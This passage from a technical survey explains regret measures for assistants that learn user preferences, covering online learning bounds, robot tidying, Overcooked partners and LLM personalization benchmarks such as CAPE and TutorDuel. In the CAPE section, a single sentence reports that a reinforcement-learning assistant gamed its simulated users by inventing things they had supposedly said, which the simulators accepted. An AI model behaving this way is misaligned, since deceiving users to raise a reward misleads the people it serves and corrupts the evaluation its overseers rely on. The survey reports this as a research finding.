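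When the person's preference switched to a different random one after episode 10, all three methods immediately got worse. BLR-HAC's accuracy fell the least in every cupboard, then recovered about as well as the transformer's in the two smaller cupboards but more slowly in the largest. Newman and colleagues suggest that the transformer makes better use of the larger amount of data there. The update rule may be another reason, because BLR-HAC has to correct each of the 25 rows separately, while one training step can change the transformer's predictions for many objects.

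The experiments used only simulated people, whose corrections always came immediately after the error and moved the object directly to the right place. Real people might correct several errors later, complain without saying what they want, or leave an error uncorrected. Newman and colleagues name user studies and other kinds of correction as future work. They also ask what happens to people whose preferences the training data doesn't represent. The method relies on its updates to adapt to these people.

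### Why a better start can lower regret

BLR-HAC's update is a form of online gradient descent, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) credits to Zinkevich. After each round, the method moves its weights a short way in the direction that would have reduced the loss in that round. For a fixed step size, the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves a bound that implies

Regret ≤ ‖θ* − θ₀‖² / (2α) + αG²T / 2

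The symbols mean:

- θ₀ is the set of weights the assistant starts with.
- θ* is the fixed set of weights that would have been best for this person over the whole run.
- ‖θ* − θ₀‖ is the distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- α is the step size.
- G is the largest possible length of the gradient, meaning how steeply the loss can change as the weights change.
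- T is the number of rounds.

The proof follows the squared distance between the current weights and θ*. In one round, this distance changes by at most

−2α · (the assistant's loss − the loss with θ*) + α²G²

If the assistant does much worse than θ* in some round, the update brings its weights closer to θ*. The term α²G² accounts for steps that overshoot. Since the squared distance to θ* can't fall below zero, the assistant can't keep doing much worse than θ* forever. Adding up the rounds and dividing by 2α gives the bound. The loss must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

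The following numbers use G = 1 and T = 400.

| Distance from the start to θ* | Step size α | Cost of the start | Cost of the steps | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 500 | 20 | 520 |

Starting at a distance of 2 instead of 10 nearly halves the bound. Reducing the step size as well cuts the bound to a fifth of its original value, because an assistant that starts close to the right answer doesn't need large steps. The best fixed step size is ‖θ* − θ₀‖ / (G√T), which gives a bound of ‖θ* − θ₀‖ · G√T. The developer can't know this distance for a new person, so in practice they have to estimate the step size.

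### When a better start doesn't help

The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on a good start. A step size of 0.1 suits people close to the typical preference, but for someone at a distance of 10 it raises the bound from 200 to 520. A developer who tunes both the start and the step size for typical users can therefore make the assistant slow to learn from unusual users.

A pretrained start can be further from a person's preference than a blank table. With a step size of 0.5, one correction to a blank table puts the right place one point ahead of the wrong one, so the robot gets that object right next time. If a pretrained table starts with the wrong place 1.5 points ahead, one correction still leaves the wrong place ahead by half a point, and the person has to correct the robot again.

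Larger steps reduce this problem, but they let a single mistake by the person overwrite what the robot has learned. Newman and colleagues tried step sizes of 1, 5 and 10 for their linear models and used 10 throughout. Large steps carry little risk with simulated people who always point to the right place, but they could be a poor choice in a real kitchen.

The start also matters less in a long interaction if the step size stays fixed. Moving from the first row of the table to the second saves 96 points whether there are 400 rounds or 40,000, but over 40,000 rounds the steps add 10,000 points. If a person's preference changes, the agent has already moved toward the old preference, so its distance from the new one matters more than the quality of its original start.

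These figures are upper limits on regret, so a smaller figure doesn't guarantee lower regret. They also apply to the loss being minimised. For BLR-HAC's rule, that loss is how far the chosen place outscores the right one in the table, so the bound doesn't directly limit the number of corrections.

### Corrections that are only improvements

BLR-HAC assumes that the person moves an object to exactly the right place. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) had already shown that a similar update works when a correction is an improvement but not necessarily the best answer. In its model, a system offers a result, such as a list of web pages, and the user responds with a somewhat better one. The response shows which result the user prefers, but not how good either one is.

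Their *preference perceptron* adds the features of the user's result to its weights and subtracts those of its own. This is BLR-HAC's update with α = 1, except that the weights start at zero. If every correction achieves at least a share κ of the possible improvement, total regret is at most

2R · ‖w*‖ · √T / κ

where w* is the user's true set of weights and R is the largest possible length of a feature vector. Suppose that moving a plate to its best place would gain a person 8 points, but they move it to a nearer place that gains 2. If all their corrections are like this, κ is 0.25 and the bound is four times what it would be with perfect corrections. The algorithm doesn't need to know κ, and the full version of the bound adds a term for corrections that fall short of the standard.

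Because the weights start at zero, ‖w*‖ is also the distance from the starting weights to the correct weights. If the same update starts from any other weights w₀, the gradient-descent bound uses ‖w* − w₀‖ instead, provided the step size suits that distance. At least in theory, then, an agent can start from pretrained weights and still learn from this weaker kind of correction.

Shivaswamy and Joachims show that updating only once every k rounds multiplies the regret bound by √k. For a preference perceptron in the 25-object cupboard, updating between episodes instead of after every placement would make the bound five times as high.

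They also checked whether ordinary behaviour provides usable corrections. In data from 16 students who used Google to answer questions, they moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the first list. Human assessors judged the new list better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derived the coactive update from a more general method for teaching robots through corrections and obtained the same √T growth in regret.

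### Making one correction count for more

No algorithm can improve on √T growth in regret in every coactive problem. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this using situations that have no features in common, so nothing learned in one helps in the next. BLR-HAC's table has the same problem on a small scale, because each object has its own row. Describing objects or places by features they share lets one correction apply to many cases.

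*Pack It My Way* (2026) stores a correction as a relationship between objects so that the robot can reuse it in a new layout. After the robot places an object, the resident corrects it through either a human expert or a voice agent. The robot records where the object belongs relative to two others instead of its absolute position. The researchers then rearrange those two objects, and the robot has to apply the same relationship without further help.

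*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) describes APOLLO, a system that trains a small model for each user and room from five earlier arrangements. The model learns which objects the user tends to keep together, but it has no pretraining on other users. If its two best guesses are nearly tied, a language model decides instead, so the system uses general knowledge where personal data is lacking.

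On an existing benchmark with 72 users, Collin and Ayub found that the small model and the language model each placed 59% of objects correctly on average, while APOLLO, which combines them, placed 61%. APOLLO sent 23% of objects to the language model, which cut the estimated time per case from 4.85 to 1.12 seconds. The gain in speed is more convincing than the two-point gain in accuracy, because they chose the threshold for sending objects to the language model by comparing predictions they had already collected.

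A harder benchmark also includes objects that the user wants left alone. The small model recognised 56% of these and the language model 22%, but the small model placed only 17% of the remaining objects correctly, compared with 30% for the language model. The combination recognised 47% of the objects to leave alone and placed 25% of the rest correctly. A language model generated the users in this benchmark, so the results may not carry over to real households.

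### Learning a start from earlier people

A developer can also learn θ₀ from the people an assistant has already served. This is meta-learning, which uses experience with earlier tasks to learn new ones faster. MAML, a well-known method, looks for starting weights from which one or a few gradient steps are enough to learn each new task. Reptile is a simpler version of MAML.

*Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) explains when this works by treating each task as a separate online learning problem. For an assistant, a task would be one person. After each person, the algorithm computes which weights would have been best for them, then moves the start for the next person toward those weights. In one version, the start is the average of everyone's best weights so far.

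Regret per person then depends on how far apart people's best weights are. Khodak and colleagues prove that after many tasks, average regret is roughly proportional to D*√m, where D* is the greatest distance between any two tasks' best weights and m is the number of rounds per task. Without a learned start, the standard bound has D in place of D*, where D is the greatest distance between any two sets of weights the learner could choose. If D is 20 and D* is 4, the learned start cuts the bound to about a fifth. If D* equals D, the learned start gives no real advantage, but it doesn't make the bound much worse either.

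Even with unlimited experience of other people, the regret per person doesn't fall to zero, because the assistant still has to learn what is particular to each one. Khodak and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this result by more than a constant factor.

*Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (2019), a second paper by the same researchers, replaces D* with the typical distance from the average, so one very unusual person has less influence on the bound. Its algorithm also learns the step size from earlier tasks and can move the start over time if the population changes.

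The average is a good start only if people are grouped around it. Suppose four people's best values for one weight are 8, 9, 11 and 12. The mean squared distance to these values is 2.5 from their average, 10, and 102.5 from 0. If the values are instead −10, −10, 10 and 10, the average is 0, so the learned start is the same as the blank one and is far from everyone's best value. BLR-HAC can do better here once it has some of a person's history, because its transformer can use that history to give people from different clusters different starting tables. It can't do this before it has any history.

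### TALENTS: switching between types of partner

Another way to handle distinct groups is to keep a separate response for each one and identify which group the partner belongs to. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, which takes this approach and was developed for a version of Overcooked with two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes the method more fully.

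Before meeting a new partner, the researchers:

1. record games between many simulated cooks,
2. train a network called a variational autoencoder to compress each cook's recent play into a few numbers from which it can predict their next actions,
3. sort these numbers into clusters, each representing a type of partner, and
4. train one cooperating agent with partners generated from every cluster, telling it which cluster each partner comes from.

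During play, nobody tells the agent the partner's type. Each cluster predicts the partner's next action, and the agent gives more weight to clusters that predict well. It then acts as it learned to act with the type that has the most weight. During the game, the agent updates only these few weights, one per cluster, and its networks don't change.

The weights follow the Fixed Share rule, which keeps tracking regret low by returning a small part of the total weight to all the options after each step. For example, three equally weighted types might give the partner's actual choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After ten such actions, the first type is far ahead. If the partner then changes and the probabilities reverse, an agent that multiplies the weights by these probabilities without sharing needs 16 actions before the third type takes the lead, while an agent that also shares out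 10% of the weight after each action needs two.

Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner halfway through an episode. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step stayed committed to the first partner's type and earned less in the second half.

Low regret in predicting a partner's actions doesn't guarantee a high team score, because a small prediction error could lead the agent to choose a badly matched response. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* states that with a truly new partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the most similar type from training. But the algorithm's loss measures how well each cluster predicts the partner's actions, so the theory guarantees less than this statement suggests.

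### Tests with simulated partners and people

The fuller account compares TALENTS with two agents that don't base their behaviour on an inferred partner type. GAMMA trained with partners from a similar generative model but didn't sort them into types. The plain best-response agent trained directly with the original simulated cooks. The researchers trained each agent with three different populations of cooks and tested it with 12 new partners. These are the average scores over the three populations.

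| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 758 | 624 | 445 |
| Hallway | 640 | 542 | 420 |
| Forced Coordination | 42 | 39 | 62 |
| Ring | 604 | 384 | 422 |

TALENTS was clearly best in three kitchens but lost to the plain best response in Forced Coordination, where the layout strictly divides the work between the cooks. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* attributes the loss to training with many unskilled or uncooperative partners, with whom the agent rarely earned any reward. An average over all four kitchens would hide this weakness because scores in Forced Coordination are much lower than in the others.

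The choice of training population also strongly affected the scores. In the Ring kitchen, the plain best-response agent scored 289 and 336 with two of the populations but 640 with the third, almost the same as TALENTS with 648. Both the third population and the test partners consisted of cooks with varied preferences for actions. Some of TALENTS' advantage may therefore disappear when a simpler agent has the right training partners. The baseline's score also varied between versions of the work. Li and colleagues reported an average of only 90 for the plain best response in the same kitchen, using somewhat different populations.

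In the study with people, 119 participants each played in one of three kitchens, spending four minutes with each of the three agents. The researchers slowed the agents down to human speed. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the plain best response for trust and for how smoothly the team worked, but *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports no such difference from GAMMA. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging from the reported statistics, about 86 people remained for the scores and 64 for the ratings.

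No participants played with the version of TALENTS that lacks the sharing step, so the study can't separate the benefit of a good start from the benefit of switching types during the game. It also doesn't show how the agent would do with someone unlike all of its clusters. TALENTS can recognise a familiar type within a few actions, but it can only choose among the types it already has, whereas a BLR-HAC table can eventually move to almost any combination of objects and places, one correction at a time.

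## Applying both measures to language-model assistants

One student who asks a language model why a theorem is true may want a proof, while another wants a mental picture. The hidden preference θ is then the kind of explanation the student prefers, and a correct answer can still be the wrong kind. An evaluator has to decide whether to count every such mismatch or only a mismatch in the last answer.

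Simple regret is the value of the best possible final answer for this person minus the value of the final answer they got. Cumulative regret adds up this difference over every answer the person saw, including those the assistant gave while it was still learning.

Suppose an assistant writes weekly reports for a manager who wants one of four layouts, all equally likely. A report is worth 1 in the right layout and 0 in any of the other three. The assistant can also use a plain layout, which is worth 0.7 whichever of the four the manager wants.

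| Reports written | Cumulative regret, plain layout | Cumulative regret, trying layouts | Simple regret, plain layout | Simple regret, trying layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

Trying out layouts is the better plan for any series of three or more reports if only the last one matters, but it takes a series of five to match the alternative if every report matters.

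The assistant could also ask which layout the manager likes. Neither simple nor cumulative regret penalizes the question, so asking is always the better choice, unless the evaluator adds a penalty to cumulative regret for the burden on the manager. Asking is then worthwhile if the penalty is less than 0.3 times a report's value for a single report, or up to 1.5 times for ten reports.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) contrasts its cumulative measure with the evaluation of an earlier method, UserAlign. UserAlign finds the best response for one user by having that user compare candidates. Its developers report how often the final response wins and how many comparisons it took to find. The responses that the user rejected along the way don't lower the win rate.

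### Five questions, then one answer

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that may ask a new user five questions before it writes one answer. Only the answer gets a score, so the score is a form of simple regret. The paper's method is CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation).

The test problems come from medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and commonsense reasoning, with 50 simulated users per problem. In CAPE, each problem has 15 possible preferences, such as humour, formal definitions or real-world examples. A typical user cares about only two to four of them, so a randomly chosen question will usually get the reply that the user has no preference.

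CAPE compensates by using correlations between preferences. Before it meets anyone, it fits a model to the complete preference profiles of other users. The model predicts how much a user wants preference c as

v_c = β_c · z + ε

where z records which questions the user has answered and what they said, β_c is a set of weights learned from other users, and ε is random error. The whole model has about 12,000 weights.

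Bayesian updating is easiest to follow in a second version of CAPE, which sorts users into types. Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal. A conversational tone appeals to 90% of casual users and 20% of formal users, while formal definitions appeal to 10% of casual users and 80% of formal users. If a new user says they don't want a conversational tone, the probability that they are formal rises from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. The probability that they want formal definitions also rises, from 45% to 72%, although nobody has asked them about definitions.

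After each reply, CAPE can select either the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the user's other preferences or the one whose answer is hardest to predict. In an example from Bose and colleagues, it next selects a question about humour if the user wants a conversational tone, and one about formal definitions if not. After the fifth reply, CAPE predicts the full profile, including preferences the questions didn't cover, and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

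GPT-4.1 also judges how well the answer fits the user's true profile. The reported score is

% of Oracle = 100 · (S_method − S_generic) / (S_oracle − S_generic)

where S_generic is the score of an answer written with no information about the user, and S_oracle is the score of one written with the true profile. Subtracting the result from 100 gives simple regret as a share of what personalisation could have gained. CAPE's average of 80.8% is therefore a regret of 19.2%.

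| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Commonsense | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

The middle row is more informative about the value of asking than CAPE's lead over reinforcement learning, which Bose and colleagues emphasise. An assistant that asks nothing and assumes the average preferences of other users gets 75.5%. This score is zero-shot in the strict no-contact sense, and it beats the reinforcement-learning assistant in three of the four domains. Five well-chosen questions add 5.3 points, or about one point each.

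CAPE matched reinforcement learning with 2.5 times fewer questions in mathematics and seven times fewer in medicine. In the other two domains, reinforcement learning did worse with 15 questions than CAPE did with one. But in those domains, simply assuming that each person had the average profile already worked better than reinforcement learning with five questions. Much of CAPE's advantage there therefore comes from its first guess.

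Choosing questions carefully helped only a little. Adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the oracle, and random ones closed 21%. The assistant needed six random questions to do as well as it did with five adaptive ones. CAPE's inferences from the replies mattered more. Without the correlations between preferences, its score improved very slowly however many questions it asked.

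### Why reinforcement learning asked everyone the same questions

The reinforcement-learning assistant is a language model with 8 billion weights. In training, it received one reward per conversation, based on the final answer, and had to learn from that reward which of its five questions had helped. With 15 preferences to ask about, there are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions. CAPE learned from the same kind of profiles, but it received each user's preferences one by one, so it didn't have to learn which questions had helped from a single reward.

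The assistant trained with reinforcement learning settled on nearly fixed lists of questions. Bose and colleagues measured how often the next question changed when two users answered the same question differently. It changed 39% to 62% of the time for CAPE and 0% to 28% for reinforcement learning. The 0% came from mathematics, which was also the domain where reinforcement learning scored highest, so a fixed list can do fairly well on average.

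Changing the questions does not guarantee learning either. CollabLLM, a language model trained for general conversation, changed its next question in mathematics more often than CAPE did (44% against 39%), but it reached only 26% of Oracle because most of its questions were about generic topics.

### What the user's effort is worth

The % of Oracle score doesn't count the user's effort in answering questions. If a fully personalised answer is worth 1 point more to a user than a generic one, CAPE's five questions gain the user an average of 0.053 points over assuming the average profile. A user who would give up more than about 0.01 points to avoid each question is better off with no questions. Five questions are probably worth answering for a decision about medical treatment, but may be too many for a quick query about a recipe.

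Asking users about their preferences can also make an answer worse. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when leading models tried this, 29% of attempts produced an answer that fitted the user less well than a generic one.

All the users in the CAPE tests are simulated. They answer briefly and consistently, whereas real users may contradict themselves or not know what they want until they see it. When Bose and colleagues let the simulated users elaborate, the reinforcement-learning assistant learned to exploit them by inventing things they had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated users accepted these claims.

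*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) reports how many questions each agent asked, so an agent's score can include a penalty for each one. The agents prepare breakfast in a text-based simulation of a home and can ask the user something at any point. The simulated users have preferences about ingredients, toppings, equipment, serving places and the order of steps, and an average of 5.5 preferences apply to each task. Timing matters more here than in CAPE, because a question about milk is of little use once the agent has poured it.

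| Agent, with users not seen in training | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct (reasons in writing before acting) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO (trained to ask) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Ranked by the first column alone, the agent that asks 22 questions about one breakfast is the best of the four that don't know the preferences. Patel and colleagues call that number impractical. Suppose that each question costs the user a fixed number of percentage points of satisfaction. The best choice is then:

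- to ask before every action, if a question costs less than 0.6 points,
- Reflection-DPO, if it costs between 0.6 and 0.9 points,
- ReAct, if it costs between 0.9 and 3.4 points, and
- never to ask, if it costs more than that.

Since 5.5 preferences apply to a typical task, satisfying one more of them adds about 18 points. Reflection-DPO is therefore the best choice only if a question bothers the user about a thirtieth to a twentieth as much as a violated preference. Patel and colleagues did not penalise questions in training, and they say the agent asks more than it needs to. An agent trained with a penalty for questions might do better over a wider range of these ratios.

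A comparator that already has the user's preferences never needs to ask about them, so its actions can't show an agent when to ask. Reflection-DPO learns from a teacher model of this kind. When the teacher acts differently from the agent, the agent proposes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. The question becomes a training example if including it makes that action sufficiently more likely. An agent trained to copy the teacher without this step asked about one question per task and satisfied only 16.5% of preferences, fewer than the agent that never asks.

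### When every answer shown counts

Puech and colleagues measure cumulative regret in TutorDuel, a benchmark in which an assistant has to learn how a student likes things explained. Each student asks 24 questions. For every question, the assistant shows two answers in different teaching styles and the student picks one. The six styles are a rigorous proof, worked examples, leading questions, an intuitive analogy, a short summary and step-by-step coaching. The assistant starts with no preference data, but it can apply what it learns from earlier students to later ones.

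Since the student sees both answers, both count. Strong regret for one question is

r = 2 · U(best) − U(first answer) − U(second answer)

where U is the value of an answer to this student, and "best" is the best of the six. Suppose the six answers are worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Showing the best and the fourth-best has a regret of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Two styles picked at random have an average regret of 0.667.

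Even an assistant that knows the student perfectly has some regret, because it has to show two different answers. The least it can pay is the gap between the best answer and the second-best, here 0.1. Puech and colleagues call the sum of these gaps the floor, G, and subtract it. Their benchmark score is the share of the remaining regret that an assistant avoids compared with random pairs:

score = 100 · (R_random − R) / (R_random − G)

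In the example, the score is 100 · (0.667 − 0.4) / (0.667 − 0.1), or 47.

CODuel, the method Puech and colleagues propose, has 44% to 48% less excess regret than random pairs, but only 34% to 36% less total regret, because the total includes the floor. The reduction in excess regret is better for judging the learning method, since no method that shows two answers can avoid the floor. The reduction in total regret is better for judging the product, because its designers could choose to show only one answer, though the assistant would then lose the comparison it learns from.

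Strong regret also penalizes a poor second answer as much as a poor first one. This is reasonable if students read both answers carefully, but a poor second answer does much less harm to a student who glances at it and ignores it.

### How CODuel uses earlier students

CODuel models the student's choice with the same kind of formula that De Peuter and Kaski use for accepting advice, so the better answer usually wins but not always. It then works as follows:

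1. After each student leaves, it updates a model of how preferences vary across students. The next student's estimate starts from this model.
2. After every choice, it revises its estimate for the current student.
3. For the next question, it considers every pair of styles and adds the pair's expected regret now to the regret it expects over the rest of the session, given what the choice would reveal.
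4. It uses the model of earlier students only while that model predicts choices better than learning about each student separately.

Puech and colleagues tested CODuel with three groups of 350 simulated students. The first group uses eight written profiles, such as a self-taught programmer or an engineer with a deadline. In the "Composite" group, every student has a different combination of seven traits. Students in the "Quirky" group also have two peculiarities each, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

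| Benchmark score | Eight profiles | Composite | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Learning about each student separately | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best two styles for each student, in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Hindsight oracle | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The hindsight oracle uses whichever preference weights turn out to work best over all of a student's questions. CODuel gets 54% to 57% of the oracle's score. Like a best response, the oracle has nothing to learn, so part of the gap is unavoidable. The same is true of the fifth row, in which each student gets the two styles that suit them best overall.

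A simulation suggests how large the unavoidable part can be. Its reference learner knows the population but not the student, as a Bayes-optimal policy does. When students formed two similar types and their choices were fairly noisy, the excess regret was 936 for learning about each student separately, 178 for CODuel and 105 for the reference learner. When preferences were spread around a single average, the figures were 850, 611 and 492, so even the reference learner had about four fifths of CODuel's excess regret.

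Using the same two styles for everyone did very badly with new students, whereas in the CAPE tests the average profile achieved most of the possible gain. The scores have different zero points, a generic answer in one case and a random pair in the other, but the similarity between old and new users also matters. Puech and colleagues chose the two styles using a development group of students. When they kept those students' profiles and changed only the topics, the two styles scored 44 and CODuel scored 54. With eight new profiles, the two styles scored 5.

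### What trying out styles costs

Removing what CODuel had learned from earlier students raised its excess regret by 29% to 31%. The benefit of learning from earlier students grew over time. With the eight new profiles, CODuel's excess regret per student fell from 3.90 in the first quarter of the run to 3.19 in the last, while excess regret from learning about each student separately stayed at about 4.6. A service with more students would therefore report lower average excess regret for the same method.

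Planning ahead, the third step in the list, made little difference. Removing it raised excess regret by 3.9% in the first group, lowered it by 1.4% in the second and had no clear effect in the third. Puech and colleagues also tried two standard methods for bandit problems that sometimes test a less likely guess about the student by acting on it. In the development group, these methods raised excess regret by 13% and 22%, because the student had to read the answers that tested the guess. Those answers would not have added to simple regret.

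Learning from earlier students can also do harm if they have nothing in common with the next one. Puech and colleagues tested this on two populations. In one, preferences had no pattern across students. In the other, they shuffled the style labels separately for each student, so that one student's taste for proofs provided no information about another's. In both cases, CODuel's excess regret stayed within 1% of that of learning about each student separately.

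The protection comes from the fourth step. Without it, excess regret in the first of these populations was 13% higher than with separate learning. Competing methods that share information between students raised it by 48% to 207%. But removing the step lowered excess regret by 1.5% in the Composite group, where students did have something in common.

### How far to trust the simulated judge

The value of each answer in TutorDuel comes from a language model, gpt-6-luna, which reads a description of a student and chooses between two answers as that student would. To check the model's choices, two of the researchers did the same task for 204 pairs of answers. The model's choices matched one researcher's 74.0% of the time and the other's 73.0% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. On the 142 pairs where the researchers agreed, the model's choice matched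 theirs 84% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model reads a description roughly as well as another careful reader. It is weaker evidence about real students, since neither reader was one of the students described and one reader had written the profiles. Puech and colleagues also point out that a student's preferred style may not be the one that helps them learn.

The model's choices also depended somewhat on which answer came first, so Puech and colleagues averaged over both orders. They also repeated the test with a second model as the judge, and CODuel was still the best method, with scores of 59, 55 and 53. The two judges preferred the same answer in about 81% of comparisons, but their differences affect the regret. For each student, Puech and colleagues chose the best two styles according to the first judge and scored them with the second. Across the three groups, these styles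 scored 2 to 10 points lower than the ones the second judge would have chosen. A difference of a few points between two assistants could therefore depend on the choice of judge.

### Adaptation from one session to the next

Each TutorDuel student appears in only one session, whereas *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) follows the same simulated user through ten sessions of five turns each. The simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities, including tone, length, humour and whether the explanation suits the user's knowledge. The overall score is an average over all turns, so early failures lower it.

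They measure adaptation as the slope of a straight line fitted to the ten session scores. The slope is the average change in score per session, and it is a simpler summary of the learning curve than adaptation latency.

The five models, all current in 2025, improved over the first three sessions and then got worse up to the sixth. After that, GPT-5 recovered somewhat, while the others changed little or kept declining. Over all ten sessions, GPT-5 had a slope of 0.0001 points per session and the other four had negative slopes. GPT-5 also had the highest average score, at 3.94.

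The models may still have learned after the third session, because Rahman and colleagues designed the later sessions to be harder, with references to earlier conversations and more emotional topics. The slope therefore combines the effects of learning and difficulty, which a comparator could separate. Suppose that a model with access to the user's full profile would score 4.8 in the first session and 4.3 in the last. An assistant that scores 3.9 in both has a slope of 0, but its regret per turn falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

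Scores also started low within each session and rose as the conversation went on, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the change of topic. An assistant can thus face a cold start again with a familiar user, because knowing how someone likes to discuss films may not help it answer a question about their taxes.

How well a model remembered facts about a user was a poor predictor of its rating. At the end of the conversations, Qwen3 recalled 43 facts per user, and 93% of them were correct. DeepSeek R1 recalled 17, with 86% correct, but its average rating was 28% higher. Asking the models to update a short summary of the user's preferences after every turn raised GPT-5's score from 3.94 to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91, but it didn't help the other three.

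Humans checked these ratings less than the choices in TutorDuel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played all 50 users and gave all the ratings, and Rahman and colleagues compared its judgements with their own for only five of those users.

### Counting edits

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, include corrections among the signals from which an agent can learn about its user. Corrections are also work, which the scores in CAPE, TutorDuel, ADAPT and LikeBench leave out. For an assistant that drafts emails or reports, the time people spend editing may be the most direct measure of regret. Over a series of drafts, it is

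Edit regret = Σ [ time spent editing − editing time the best draft would have needed + c · questions asked ]

where c is the time it takes to answer one question. The second term is necessary because people change even an excellent draft, for example to add news that the assistant couldn't have known.

Suppose the best possible draft of an email would need half a minute of editing. Assistant A asks no questions, and its drafts take two minutes each to edit. Before the first email, Assistant B asks six questions that take half a minute each to answer, and its drafts take one minute each to edit.

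| Emails | A's edit regret | B's edit regret | Simple regret of the last draft, A | Simple regret of the last draft, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 min | 3.5 min | 1.5 min | 0.5 min |
| 3 | 4.5 min | 4.5 min | 1.5 min | 0.5 min |
| 10 | 15 min | 8 min | 1.5 min | 0.5 min |

B has the better last draft every time, but it saves the user time only after the third email. If the evaluator did not count the assistant's questions, an assistant could reduce its edit regret by asking the user to dictate the email.

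Counting changed words is easier than measuring time, but it can be misleading. Deleting a 60-word opening takes a second, while correcting one wrong date may mean searching through a calendar. A draft without edits is also hard to interpret, since the user may have been happy with it, missed a mistake, or given up on it and written the email from scratch. The evaluator should record whether the user sent the draft, to distinguish the last case from the other two.

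## Measuring regret and first impressions with real people

In a simulation, the researcher chooses θ, finds the best response to it and calculates regret by subtracting what the assistant earned from what the best response would have earned. Real people can't say how much they value every possible outcome, so the researcher doesn't know θ and can't work out what the best response would have earned. Letting the person work with a better assistant afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because by then they have practised the task, picked up habits from the first assistant and perhaps changed their mind about what they want.

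A person also meets an assistant for the first time only once. Suppose two assistants are equally good, and people score 50 points in their first session and 60 in their second because they have learned the game. If everyone tries A first, B looks 10 points better. Starting half the people with B removes this error on average, unless the habits people learn from A hurt them more with B than habits learned from B hurt them with A.

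Researchers therefore assign people a preference, infer one from their behaviour, replace them with a model or ask them for ratings.

### Giving people a preference

An evaluator who assigns preferences writes a reward function, computes the ideal behaviour under it and shows participants what the robot should do. After the participants teach the robot, the evaluator scores its behaviour with the same reward function and subtracts that score from the ideal behaviour's score.

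Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, did this with 15 people and a robot arm. Five people taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, five taught it to keep its distance from them, and five taught it to scoop with a cup and pour. Each person taught their task from scratch with four learning methods, in an order that varied between people. Every method received six inputs. For the paper's own method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings of the robot's movements. The researchers then computed

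Regret = Σ r(s) over the ideal path − Σ r(s) over the learned path

where r(s) is the assigned reward for each position s of the arm. The paper's method had significantly lower regret than all three alternatives on the distance task, and than two of them on the other tasks.

This is simple regret because only the final path counts. Six inputs can also take very different amounts of work, since guiding the arm through a whole task takes more effort than ranking two movements.

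Participants rated the paper's method as the best learner. They also said they would rather use it again than two of the alternatives, but they did not significantly prefer it to the third, which copies demonstrations. The first two alternatives took more than 15 minutes to teach and train, compared with about 10 for the other methods, and Mehta and Losey acknowledge that people may have disliked the wait.

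In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) assigned preferences to 101 people. Participants saw a picture of a correctly laid table and taught a simulated robot where the fork, knife and cup belonged. They took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. In one condition, the robot began each of the participant's rounds by showing them something it had already learned, chosen to correct a likely misconception.

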